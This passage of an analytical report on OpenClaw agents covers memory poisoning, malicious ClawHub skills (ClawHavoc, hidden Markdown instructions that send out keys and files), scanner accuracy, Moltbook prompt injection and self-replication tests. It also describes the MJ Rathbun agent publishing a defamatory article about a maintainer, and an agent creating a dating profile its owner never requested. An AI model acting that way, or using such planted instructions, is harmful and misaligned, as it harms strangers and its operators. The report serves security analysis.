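An outsider can also control what an agent learns. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in the agent's memory. Ordinary prompt injection affects the current task, but a saved instruction can affect every task that follows, including those in later sessions. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect can last long after the original source is gone. For example, if an agent saves a rule from a hostile email, the rule remains after the operator deletes the email. An attacker can also corrupt a document collection the agent searches, without touching the agent's own files.

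OpenClaw tries to prevent this by labeling each memory by origin: the owner, the agent's own work on the owner's material, an untrusted source such as a web page, or the system. The harness stores these labels in a database that the model cannot alter by writing text, so text from a web page stays labeled untrusted even if it claims to come from the owner. Dreaming never promotes untrusted text to MEMORY.md, no matter how often searches retrieve it.

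The July design page gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to remember to always download and run programs from a certain site. The owner asks for a summary, the harness labels the resulting note as untrusted, and the instruction never reaches MEMORY.md. But the same page says that the harness does not yet track where text came from within a single turn. When the owner asks for something, the harness trusts text the agent derives from a web page as much as it trusts the owner. The example seems to be such a case, so it may describe how the defence should work rather than how it worked in July.

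The two documentation pages also conflict on whether the agent's dated notes enter a prompt automatically. According to the design page, they never do, but according to *Memory overview*, the harness loads today's and yesterday's notes when the operator starts a fresh session with a reset command. Unless the harness filters those notes by origin too, an instruction planted in them could reach a new session for up to two days.

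OpenClaw defends its design partly by citing outside benchmarks, in which agents resisted poisoning better when they retrieved memories less automatically and saved them more cautiously. It does not report how often attacks on its own memory succeed. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) lists the lack of long-horizon evaluation among the field's main problems. Poisoning is especially hard to measure without such tests, because the harm can occur weeks after the attack, in a different session.

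### Remedies and how well they work

Shao and colleagues tested several simple remedies. For the two memory problems, they told the model to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. For the reorganised workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to pay attention to safety.

| What the agent learned from | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
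|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved programming strategies | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Misleading histories | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| A reorganised workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each remedy recovered only about a quarter of what the agent had lost, but the remedies take almost no effort, so a developer may as well use them. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models did little better. It raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's original level.

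Rollback is more reliable for text and code. The agent that refused 54.4% of malicious requests had the same weights as the one that refused 99.4%, so deleting its saved strategies would restore the higher rate. It would also delete everything useful the agent had learned, unless the operator could identify which strategies caused the drop. Saving versions frequently limits the loss, because the operator can go back a day instead of starting again.

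An operator who reviews each lesson before it is saved can stop a bad one from ever taking effect. OpenClaw's dreaming updates MEMORY.md without waiting for review and leaves a summary for the operator to read afterwards. But operators would soon tire of approving every note, just as they tire of approving every command, and many harmful lessons look harmless. For example, a reviewer would probably accept a note that customers appreciate refunds, because it is true.

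Retesting can reveal that an agent has learned something harmful even if no one recognised the bad lesson. An operator could keep a list of ten requests that the agent should refuse and run them in a sandbox whenever its memory, skills or weights change. If the agent's refusal rate had dropped to 54.4%, it would have about a 0.2% chance (0.544^10) of refusing all ten, assuming the requests are of the same kind and the results are independent. A smaller decline is much harder to detect, because an agent that refuses 97% of such requests would still pass the test about 74% of the time.

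The customer service agent went wrong within ten conversations, so a monthly test could come weeks too late. Dreaming changes an OpenClaw agent's memory on a regular schedule, so it makes sense to run the test right after each sweep. The list should also include a few ordinary requests where the wrong answer is tempting, such as granting an undeserved refund, because an agent can still refuse malicious code while giving away its operator's money.

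## Installing and publishing add-on skills

An agent's operator can install skills that other people have written, so the agent does not have to learn every task from experience. For example, someone who wants an agent to manage a to-do list in Todoist can install a folder that explains how to send requests to Todoist. The agent follows the folder's instructions using whatever access it already has, so installing a skill means trusting its publisher with the agent's files and accounts.

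### What a skill contains

Every skill has a file called SKILL.md, which has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The skill's folder can also hold reference material and scripts for the agent to run. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the format to a specification that Anthropic released as an open standard in October 2025. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI support skills in this format.

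The agent loads a skill in stages. At first the harness gives the model only the header of each installed skill. If the description in a header fits the task, the model reads the full instructions, and it runs a script only when the instructions call for one. An operator can therefore install many skills without filling the context window.

Most skills contain no scripts. Of the 31,132 that Liu and colleagues examined, 88.5% had only instructions. Scripts are more common on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found at least one script in 44.1% of skills there.

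An OpenClaw skill can also declare in its header what it needs, such as the key to a Todoist account. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's security analysis flags a skill whose code uses an undeclared key. But the declaration does not limit the agent, whose own settings determine what a skill can reach.

### How plain instructions do harm

A conventional code scanner searches files for suspicious commands, but a malicious instruction may contain no code for it to match. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill that tells the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys, which allow logins to other computers, and include them in its reply. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill needs no conventional exploit, because it acts through accounts the operator has already logged in to.

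According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Schmotz and colleagues redirected an agent with a few lines of Markdown, the formatting language that SKILL.md uses. An operator who reads the formatted page may not see such instructions, because Markdown allows comments that appear only in the raw file. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up documentation assistant whose hidden comment tells the agent to send the user's files to an outside site without mentioning it. They found hidden instructions in 31 of 1,218 real skills, though they chose that sample to over-represent rare problems.

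Scripts can be just as hard to judge. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) gives the example of a test skill, written by Trail of Bits, that claims to summarise a spreadsheet but also prints every environment variable. Programs often keep keys in these variables. Programmers print them for legitimate reasons too, so the command alone proves little, and a reviewer has to consider why a spreadsheet tool would need it. A language model can run this check on thousands of skills, but a harmless-sounding explanation may cause it to miss a malicious one.

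A skill may download harmful code instead of including it in its folder. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a "GIF Creator" skill that downloaded and ran ransomware. Once the user approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users think they have approved and what a skill does.

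### ClawHavoc

In January 2026 almost anybody could publish on ClawHub, and attackers had already noticed this. A publisher needed only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation dated 2 February.

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and classed 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent did part of the analysis, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi sells protection against this kind of software, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it published the names of all 341 skills so others could check them. The Hacker News (2026) reported the same totals.

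The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first, which was malware. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and on Windows it could record keystrokes. Because the malware was hosted on other sites, a scan of the skill folder would have found only what looked like installation instructions. Koi counted 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 that posed as YouTube utilities and 29 with names that imitated ClawHub's.

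The other six malicious skills used different methods. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address. Two had working code for searching a betting market, with a back door hidden around line 180.

On 16 February Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824, in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The count had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. The share among skills still on the site may have been even lower, if the 824 include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

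Other counts from the same weeks differ. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed carried malicious payloads. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* cites a count of 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The larger total may include repeated uploads that Koi counted once. If the figure for that account is right, a limit on uploads per account would have stopped much of the campaign.

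### How ClawHub's rules have changed

| | Early February 2026 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| New skill | Public at once | Hidden until automated checks pass |
| Automated checks | None | Two outside scanners and ClawHub's own review |
| Suspicious skill | No label | A label that advises caution, but users can still install it |
| Malicious skill | Stays up until users or moderators act | ClawHub does not publish it |
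| Reports | Any signed-in user can report a skill, and more than three reports hide it | Any signed-in user can report a skill |
| Publishers | Moderators can ban them | Moderators or an automated system can act against them, and they can appeal |

ClawHub first added scans by VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of dozens of antivirus programs. OpenClaw said in its announcement that the scan would run after publication, so a malicious skill could still reach some users before the result came back. Now, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release stays out of search and downloads until the checks pass. If the checks fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub does not publish the release, even if nothing is wrong with it.

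In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed the scanners VirusTotal, SkillSpector from NVIDIA, and ClawScan, the project's own system. The current version replaces VirusTotal with A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. ClawScan uses a language model to judge whether a skill's abilities fit its stated purpose, so a skill that publishes to a user's website can pass if it discloses that it does so. The project warns that a "Pass" is not a guarantee.

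ClawHub also no longer lets publishers label their own skills with topics such as "official", "verified" or "trusted". The waiting period for new accounts may be longer now, since a user's guide on ClawHub lists an error message for GitHub accounts less than 14 days old.

ClawHub can now ban publishers based on abuse signals without a moderator's decision. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, it checks publishers daily and warns those who cross a threshold, giving them a deadline. If they are still over the threshold at the first scan after the deadline, ClawHub may act automatically. This should be much faster than waiting for reports, but an honest publisher who misses the warning may have to appeal to recover their account. The old reporting rule could also hurt honest publishers, because four people acting together could hide any skill until a moderator restored it.

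### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious skills

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from under 1% to almost half, largely because they measure different things. A malicious skill has a publisher who intends harm. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not anybody intended it. A suspicious skill is one that a scanner or reviewer has flagged for a closer look. ClawHub's rules partly reflect these differences, since users report malicious skills to ClawHub but report security bugs in non-malicious skills to the publisher.

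Liu and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of the 31,132 skills they analyzed, or 26.1%. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two sites other than ClawHub, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They then removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose repositories had disappeared. Automated scanners picked out candidates from the rest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed them. The 26.1% applies only to the 31,132 skills left after filtering, although *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attaches it to all 42,447.

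The study's definition of a vulnerability includes deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that are merely risky. The most common pattern in the sample of 1,218 was an unpinned dependency, meaning the skill uses another program without specifying a version. If an attacker later takes over that program, the skill will install the attacker's version. Plenty of legitimate software has this weakness too.

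Liu and colleagues also found high-severity patterns in 5.2% of skills and say these strongly suggest malicious intent. That seems too strong, since the patterns include downloading and running a script, which many legitimate installers do. Security tools also distort the results, because software for testing a network's defences looks a lot like software for attacking one. Two-thirds of the security skills counted as vulnerable, though leaving them out lowers the overall share of vulnerable skills only slightly, to 24.8%.

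The overall figure is probably about right under the study's definition. Two researchers examined 200 skills by hand without seeing the automated results. The system had flagged 82.5% of the skills they judged vulnerable, and they agreed with 86.7% of its flags. Allowing for errors and variation between runs, Liu and colleagues estimate that the true share is between 23% and 30%.

### What the rest of a repository adds

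To study suspicious skills, Holzbauer and colleagues gathered 238,180 skills from ClawHub, two other marketplaces and GitHub. Around March 2026, ClawHub's own scanners marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, while the marketplace SkillsDirectory marked 6%. This roughly eightfold difference is unlikely to reflect an equal difference in danger.

The scanners also disagreed when they examined the same skills. Five of them each examined 27,111 skills on a third marketplace, Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

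Many skills belong to a larger software project, so Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether the project explained what looked suspicious. They randomly sampled 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and a system using GPT-5.3 had rated high-risk, and were able to download the surrounding code for 2,887. A language model then compared each of these skills with its project. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The 0.52% is a share of the flagged skills examined, so it cannot be compared directly with the 26.1% of all skills that Liu and colleagues called vulnerable.

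The result strongly suggests that most flags are false alarms, but 0.52% is probably too low an estimate of malice. The 15 skills each matched their project, and the project itself looked suspicious. This excludes malicious skills placed in unrelated, innocent projects. The researchers also gave the model at most 100 lines from each of up to three code files, so if those were the first 100, it would have missed a back door at line 180. They left ClawHub's skills out of this step because those skills had no surrounding project.

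As a check, two people reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them harmless. With a sample that small, up to about 15% of flagged projects could be harmful. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. But the method costs only about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to use it regularly.

The same study found a weakness that scanning a skill's contents would not reveal. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to code on GitHub instead of storing it. If a publisher renames their GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and put new code at the old address. The researchers found 121 skills open to this attack, including one with 2,032 downloads, and reserved the account names to protect them. ClawHub is less exposed because it stores its own copies.

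### How well ClawHub's scanners work

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the ClawHub registry grew faster than people could review it, from 33,399 skills on 20 March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June. By June, 77.86% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. Yet 85.06% of the skills whose text the researchers could read showed signs of using powerful abilities, most often running commands or connecting to the network. The researchers found these signs by matching words and patterns, so some skills may mention an ability without using it.

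In June, ClawHub displayed results from three scanners: a language model, a program that searched for fixed patterns, and VirusTotal. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills. They disagreed on 23,702 of these, and only 446 were flagged by all three.

The language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. These figures cover only skills that were still listed, so they cannot show how many malicious skills people had tried to publish.

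To test the scanners, two reviewers independently judged whether each of 180 skills was concerning enough that a person should review it. They did not see the scanners' results, and they discussed their disagreements afterward.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of other skills it left alone | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% | 67% |
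| Fixed patterns | 22% | 95% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% | 51% |

Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers thought 24% needed a closer look. But these rates apply to a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March. These were older skills that nobody had updated, so they may not be typical of the registry.

Such audits may become harder for outsiders. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and the site stopped providing the text of comments.

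### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 95 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones, so only 16% of the 590 flagged skills are malicious. It also misses five malicious skills, which users may trust more because they passed the scan.

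The same scanner's warnings would be correct much more often in a registry with a larger share of malicious skills. If 12% of the skills were malicious, as in Koi's first audit, the scanner would flag 1,140 malicious skills and 440 harmless ones, so 72% of its warnings would be correct. As a registry removes its malicious skills, a larger share of the warnings will be false.

Real scanners are probably less accurate than this one. If ClawHub's language model detected malice as well as it detected cause for concern in Xiong and Zhang's test, it would flag about 1,900 of the 10,000 skills. Only 61 of those, or about 3%, would be malicious. Users would probably start to ignore the warnings, as they do when they get too many approval requests.

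A second check can remove most false flags. If an equally accurate and independent check examined the 590 skills flagged in the first example, about 90 malicious skills and 25 harmless ones would remain flagged, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. Checking the surrounding project can serve as this second check. However, each further check also wrongly clears a few malicious skills, about five in this case.

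### Choosing how to get skills

| Option | What it stops | What it misses | Burden on contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open upload with user reports | Malicious skills that somebody has noticed | Harm to the first users | Very little |
| Scanning | Known malware and obvious tricks | Well-disguised instructions, malware stored elsewhere | Delays, false alarms and paperwork |
| Signing | Impersonation and tampering | Malicious publishers who sign their own work | Some technical setup |
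| A curated list | Most malicious skills, if reviewers read every version | Well-hidden code | Long waits, and many skills never get reviewed |
| Writing one's own | Malicious publishers | The operator's own mistakes | None, but each operator repeats the work |

Contributors to ClawHub publish their skills for free because the site does not allow paid ones. In April ClawHub (2026) labelled a skill about publishing and promotion suspicious because its instructions needed tools and passwords that the header did not declare. The label was reasonable, but the publisher may have just forgotten to declare them. Another user has published a guide on ClawHub to passing the security scan, which suggests that the rules are not obvious, but attackers can also read the guide.

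A digital signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It would prevent an attacker from passing off an altered skill as the original, but the ClawHavoc attackers could have signed their own skills. ClawHub's closest equivalent is "trusted publishing", which ties a release to a particular GitHub repository so that developers don't need to store a long-lived ClawHub password there. The project offers it for plug-in packages, but its documentation describes no equivalent for skills.

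A curated list contains only skills that somebody has reviewed. Liu and colleagues' reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that rate, reviewing the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June would take one person working full time roughly 9 to 18 years. But the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 47% of downloads, and one person could review those in one to two years. A small team could therefore protect a large share of users, although it would also have to review each new version. New contributors would benefit least, because their skills have few downloads and would wait longest for a review.

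For a simple task, an operator's safest choice is usually to write the skill. It often needs no code, and an operator who can describe the task clearly can write the instructions. The operator can also have the agent write it, which carries the same risks as other tools an agent makes for itself. Operators can also adapt a public skill, since OpenClaw requires every skill on ClawHub to carry a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. They can read the raw SKILL.md file, delete whatever the task does not need and keep the edited copy, which the original publisher cannot change later.

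## Letting the agent act among strangers and other agents

An operator who reads a skill before installing it mainly protects themselves. The people the agent then writes to did not choose the skill or the agent. OpenClaw's main safeguards also mainly protect the operator. A pairing code stops strangers from giving the agent orders, and a sandbox keeps the agent out of the operator's files, but neither limits what the agent can publish about a stranger.

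### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, and matplotlib accepts new code only from a human who can show that they understand it. Willison notes that the pull request offered a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue".

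The agent replied with a link to an article it had published about Shambaugh. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces parts of it. The agent had gone through his past contributions and accused him of hypocrisy. It claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It also presented invented details as facts and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. A second article listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

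The agent was right that the maintainers had not rejected the code on its merits. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh explains that they had left this improvement for a newcomer to learn from. He had spent longer describing and measuring it than writing it himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged the code from a human either.

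Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where somebody had linked to its blog without his account of events. Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them.

Shambaugh overstates the case when he presents it as evidence that blackmail by AI agents is no longer theoretical. A blackmailer threatens first, whereas the agent published without making a threat. It also failed to get its code accepted. He is more convincing when he warns that one person with a hundred such agents could do the same to thousands of people, many of whom would have no blog where they could respond.

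### How far a human directed it

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's fourth post on the case, includes much of the operator's statement.

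The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. The agent scheduled most of this itself. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After complaints arrived, the operator told the agent to be more professional and left it running until six days after the article appeared.

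This operator had followed some of the usual security advice. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which made it harder for any company to notice a problem. None of this protected Shambaugh, but requiring approval before the agent published anything about a named person might have. The article was about 1,100 words long, so checking it would have taken around five minutes.

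The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, not back down, and defend free speech. Its "only real rule" forbids being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and permits everything else. Nothing in the file looks like an attempt to get around a model's refusals. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to edit it, so the agent may have written them itself. The operator also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a forum for agents.

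Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human pretended to be an agent. The account was active for 59 hours without a long break and produced researched posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The operator's own writing has spelling mistakes and a different style.

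This is good evidence that a model wrote the article, and it makes the 5% look reasonable. It is much weaker evidence about who had the idea, because one short message asking for an angry reply would have left the same traces. The main evidence that no such message was sent is the word of the operator, who is anonymous and has a reason to play down their part. The agent's apology and the absence of further attacks also fit that account. OpenClaw saves a record of each exchange to disk, so the operator could have helped to settle the question by publishing the logs. Even if the operator sent no such message, they built an agent that could publish about strangers and told it not to ask first.

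### MoltMatch

An agent can also misrepresent its own operator. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to sites for agents. In February 2026 he found that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening potential matches. He had not told it to do this, and he said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

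Luo's instruction was probably broad enough to include a dating site, so it is risky to tell an agent that can open accounts to "explore". He could delete the profile, but anyone who had already replied to it would have been dealing with a man who did not know it existed. AFP also found a prominent MoltMatch profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. People were stealing photographs for dating profiles long before agents existed, so that case may have more to do with the site's checks than with agents.

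### Maintainers' rules on agent contributions

Matplotlib already had a clear, published policy on generative AI when the agent MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request that breached it (Larson, 2026). Larson adds that, judging by its website, the agent published the article within four days of being deployed.

Maintainers adopt such rules because an agent can produce code much faster than a volunteer can review it. Talk Python's *AI Contributions and Maintainer Load in Open Source* (2026) describes a 13,000-line pull request submitted without prior discussion. A maintainer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 26 hours to review it. The episode's summary also reports that AI-generated noise overwhelmed the bug bounty of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, and that the maintainer of Jazzband, a group that looks after Python projects, called its situation an "apocalypse".

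Matplotlib's rule spares maintainers from having to prove that a model wrote the code, because they can ask the contributor to explain it. But an agent can write an explanation too, so the rule works best against agents that admit what they are, as MJ Rathbun did. This gives operators a reason to hide an agent behind a human name, since its code may then be more likely to be accepted.

Developers can solve part of the problem by having the agent look for a project's AI policy before it submits anything and stop if the policy requires a human. This check takes a few seconds per project, but it would have prevented much of the experiment that MJ Rathbun's operator was running, since matplotlib is one of many projects struggling with contributions from agents.

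### Simulated towns

Researchers had agents interact with each other for years before anyone let them interact with strangers. In Park and colleagues' virtual town, one character started with the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed the invitation on in conversation, and five of those invited turned up. Some characters also made mistakes, such as walking into shops after closing time or into a one-person bathroom already in use.

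These mistakes could not harm anyone outside the town, and the researchers could stop the program and start again. The same is true of AI Town, an open-source kit that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released later that year for hobbyists to build similar towns. Project Sid raised the number of characters to about 1,000 in 2024. Chirper.ai, a social network for AI characters, had about 65,000.

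### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where agents could post and humans could only read. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Most ran on OpenClaw, on their operators' own computers, with whatever access the operators had given them.

An operator signed an agent up by giving it Moltbook's skill and confirming ownership with a post on X. The skill's SKILL.md file contained instructions for posting and commenting through shell commands, and for checking the site at intervals of at least four hours. It also included suggested topics, such as something the agent had "helped your human with today". On each visit, the agent fetched Moltbook's current instructions and followed them. OpenClaw's heartbeat triggered these visits, so the operator did not need to do anything further.

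This meant that Moltbook's owner could change the behaviour of every agent that used the skill by editing one file, and so could anyone who broke into the site. 404 Media reported on 31 January that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent's account. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to the database in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Anyone who found the key could read and change 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Schlicht had said he "didn't write one line of code" for Moltbook, because he had directed an AI assistant to build it.

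With a stolen token, a stranger could post as an agent but could not run commands on its operator's computer. Changing existing posts was potentially more dangerous, because a stranger could put a prompt injection in front of thousands of agents at once. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's report. It also went offline for a time and replaced all the tokens.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents each on average. The site did not limit how fast one person could register them. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. By June the site listed almost 2.9 million registered agents and described about 207,000 of them, or 7%, as verified by a human.

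### How much of it humans steered

Moltbook's most famous posts suggested that agents had become conscious, founded a religion and turned against humanity. To find out how much of this came from people, Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over the site's first two weeks and examined their timing. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who tells an agent to post does so at irregular times.

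For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Evenly spaced posts score 0. Of these 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were ambiguous. These are shares of accounts, so Shambaugh is wrong to cite the study as showing that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity.

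The scores probably understate how many agents ran by themselves. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts on a random quarter of its visits. Its expected score is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, so it would count as ambiguous even if nobody had prompted it. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. The outage can also raise scores. An account with 60 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 44-hour gap, scores about 1.1 and would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left that gap out.

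Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous, so the main check on the method was to see which accounts returned first after the outage, when operators had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that human-operated agents returned first, but says elsewhere in the paper that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did. Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times given are almost 68 hours apart. Because of these contradictions, the check adds little support for the method.

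Li also traced six popular themes to the first account that posted about each.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold |
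| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the themes started with a clearly autonomous account. Li argues that their decline shows people had been keeping them going. But "my human" fell further than four of the other five themes, and that phrase came from Moltbook's own SKILL.md, so a decline does not necessarily point to human prompting. Operators may also have lost interest after the first week.

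The evidence of manipulation is clearer for comments. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial collection (131,399 of 405,707), nearly all on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. One person could have run all four accounts with a script, although the comments varied more in content than Li expected from a single operator.

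Humans could also post on Moltbook without an agent. Reece Rogers of *Wired* did so by copying the commands the site gave to agents. Moltbook then added a puzzle that a model can solve faster than a person, but a person can pass the puzzle to a model. The early headlines about agents plotting against humanity were therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. The agents could still have been harmful, since an agent can follow a human's bad idea as readily as one of its own.

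### Whether the agents influenced one another

If agents adopt ideas from one another, one bad instruction could spread through thousands of computers. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), from the University of Maryland and Mohamed bin Zayed University, found little sign that agents on Moltbook influence one another, and describes their behavior as "interaction without influence". The average meaning of posts soon became almost the same from day to day, but individual posts remained very different. Agents did not adapt to feedback or to the agents they had talked to, and none became a lasting leader.

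An average over tens of thousands of varied posts a day would change little even if no agent read the others' posts, so its steadiness is not surprising. The lack of adaptation is more informative, and it fits Ning Li's finding that agents rarely returned a comment. Only about 1% of the links between commenters and authors ran in both directions, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks.

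*MoltNet* (2026) reports more influence, based on a month of data on 148,000 agents. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from their stated personalities. Early hostile posts in a thread led to more conflict in the replies, though agents usually dropped out of a quarrel instead of escalating it.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Maryland team looked for lasting changes, but a model that replies in a thread has the hostile posts in its prompt, so it can pick up their tone without retaining anything the next day. The response to upvotes is harder to interpret, because an operator who sees a post succeed may tell the agent to write more.

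Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for instructions that other agents might act on. They searched 39,026 posts by keyword and found that 7,173, or 18.4%, contained language such as "run", "must" or "how to". One such word was enough, so harmless advice could count. In 5,712 comments, agents endorsed posts more often than they warned against them, but they warned against posts with instructions more often than against other posts. Manik and Wang see the extra warnings as a form of social regulation, but their keywords for warnings included "unsafe" and "risky", which may be more common in any discussion of technical advice.

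Ning Li cites an analysis by Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections, or hostile instructions aimed at agents, in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. Nobody has shown how many agents obeyed them. Studying the posts can't show this, because the effects would appear on an operator's computer and perhaps never on Moltbook. Whatever the number, an operator who wants an agent to take part can reduce the risk by running it on a separate machine with no private files and checking each new version of Moltbook's instructions before the agent follows it.

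### Agents that pay for themselves

The mission stated on MJ Rathbun's website was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code". Some developers want agents to do this literally, by earning money, paying for their own hosting and starting copies of themselves. Cryptocurrency makes this easier because a program can hold the key to a wallet, while a bank normally requires a person's identity documents.

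Keeping an agent running is cheap. Suppose an agent wakes 48 times a day and uses 10,000 tokens each time, or 14.4 million tokens a month. At the rate AISI estimated for long tests with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, that would cost about $12 a month. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, it would cost about 17 cents. If a small server brought the monthly total to $20, an operator could put $500 in the agent's wallet and leave it running unattended for two years, even if it earned nothing. An agent that did useful work would spend the money much faster, and one that copied itself would have to split the money with the copy.

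An agent like OpenClaw is also easy to copy because it consists of public code and a handful of text files. If it runs on a rented model, there are no weights to copy, but the provider can cut off every copy that uses the same account. Running an open-weight model avoids that risk but requires a much more expensive machine.

In demonstrations, models have managed many of the separate steps of replicating themselves. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests of getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights, and installing a copy and keeping it running. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that kept running reliably. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose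 a credible threat of replicating. Those models are now old, and the best current ones would very likely do better.

It may be harder for an agent to earn enough to cover its own costs. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model gave discounts and sold some goods below cost. A later trial with newer models did better, but people still restocked the shelves and Anthropic still paid for the models.

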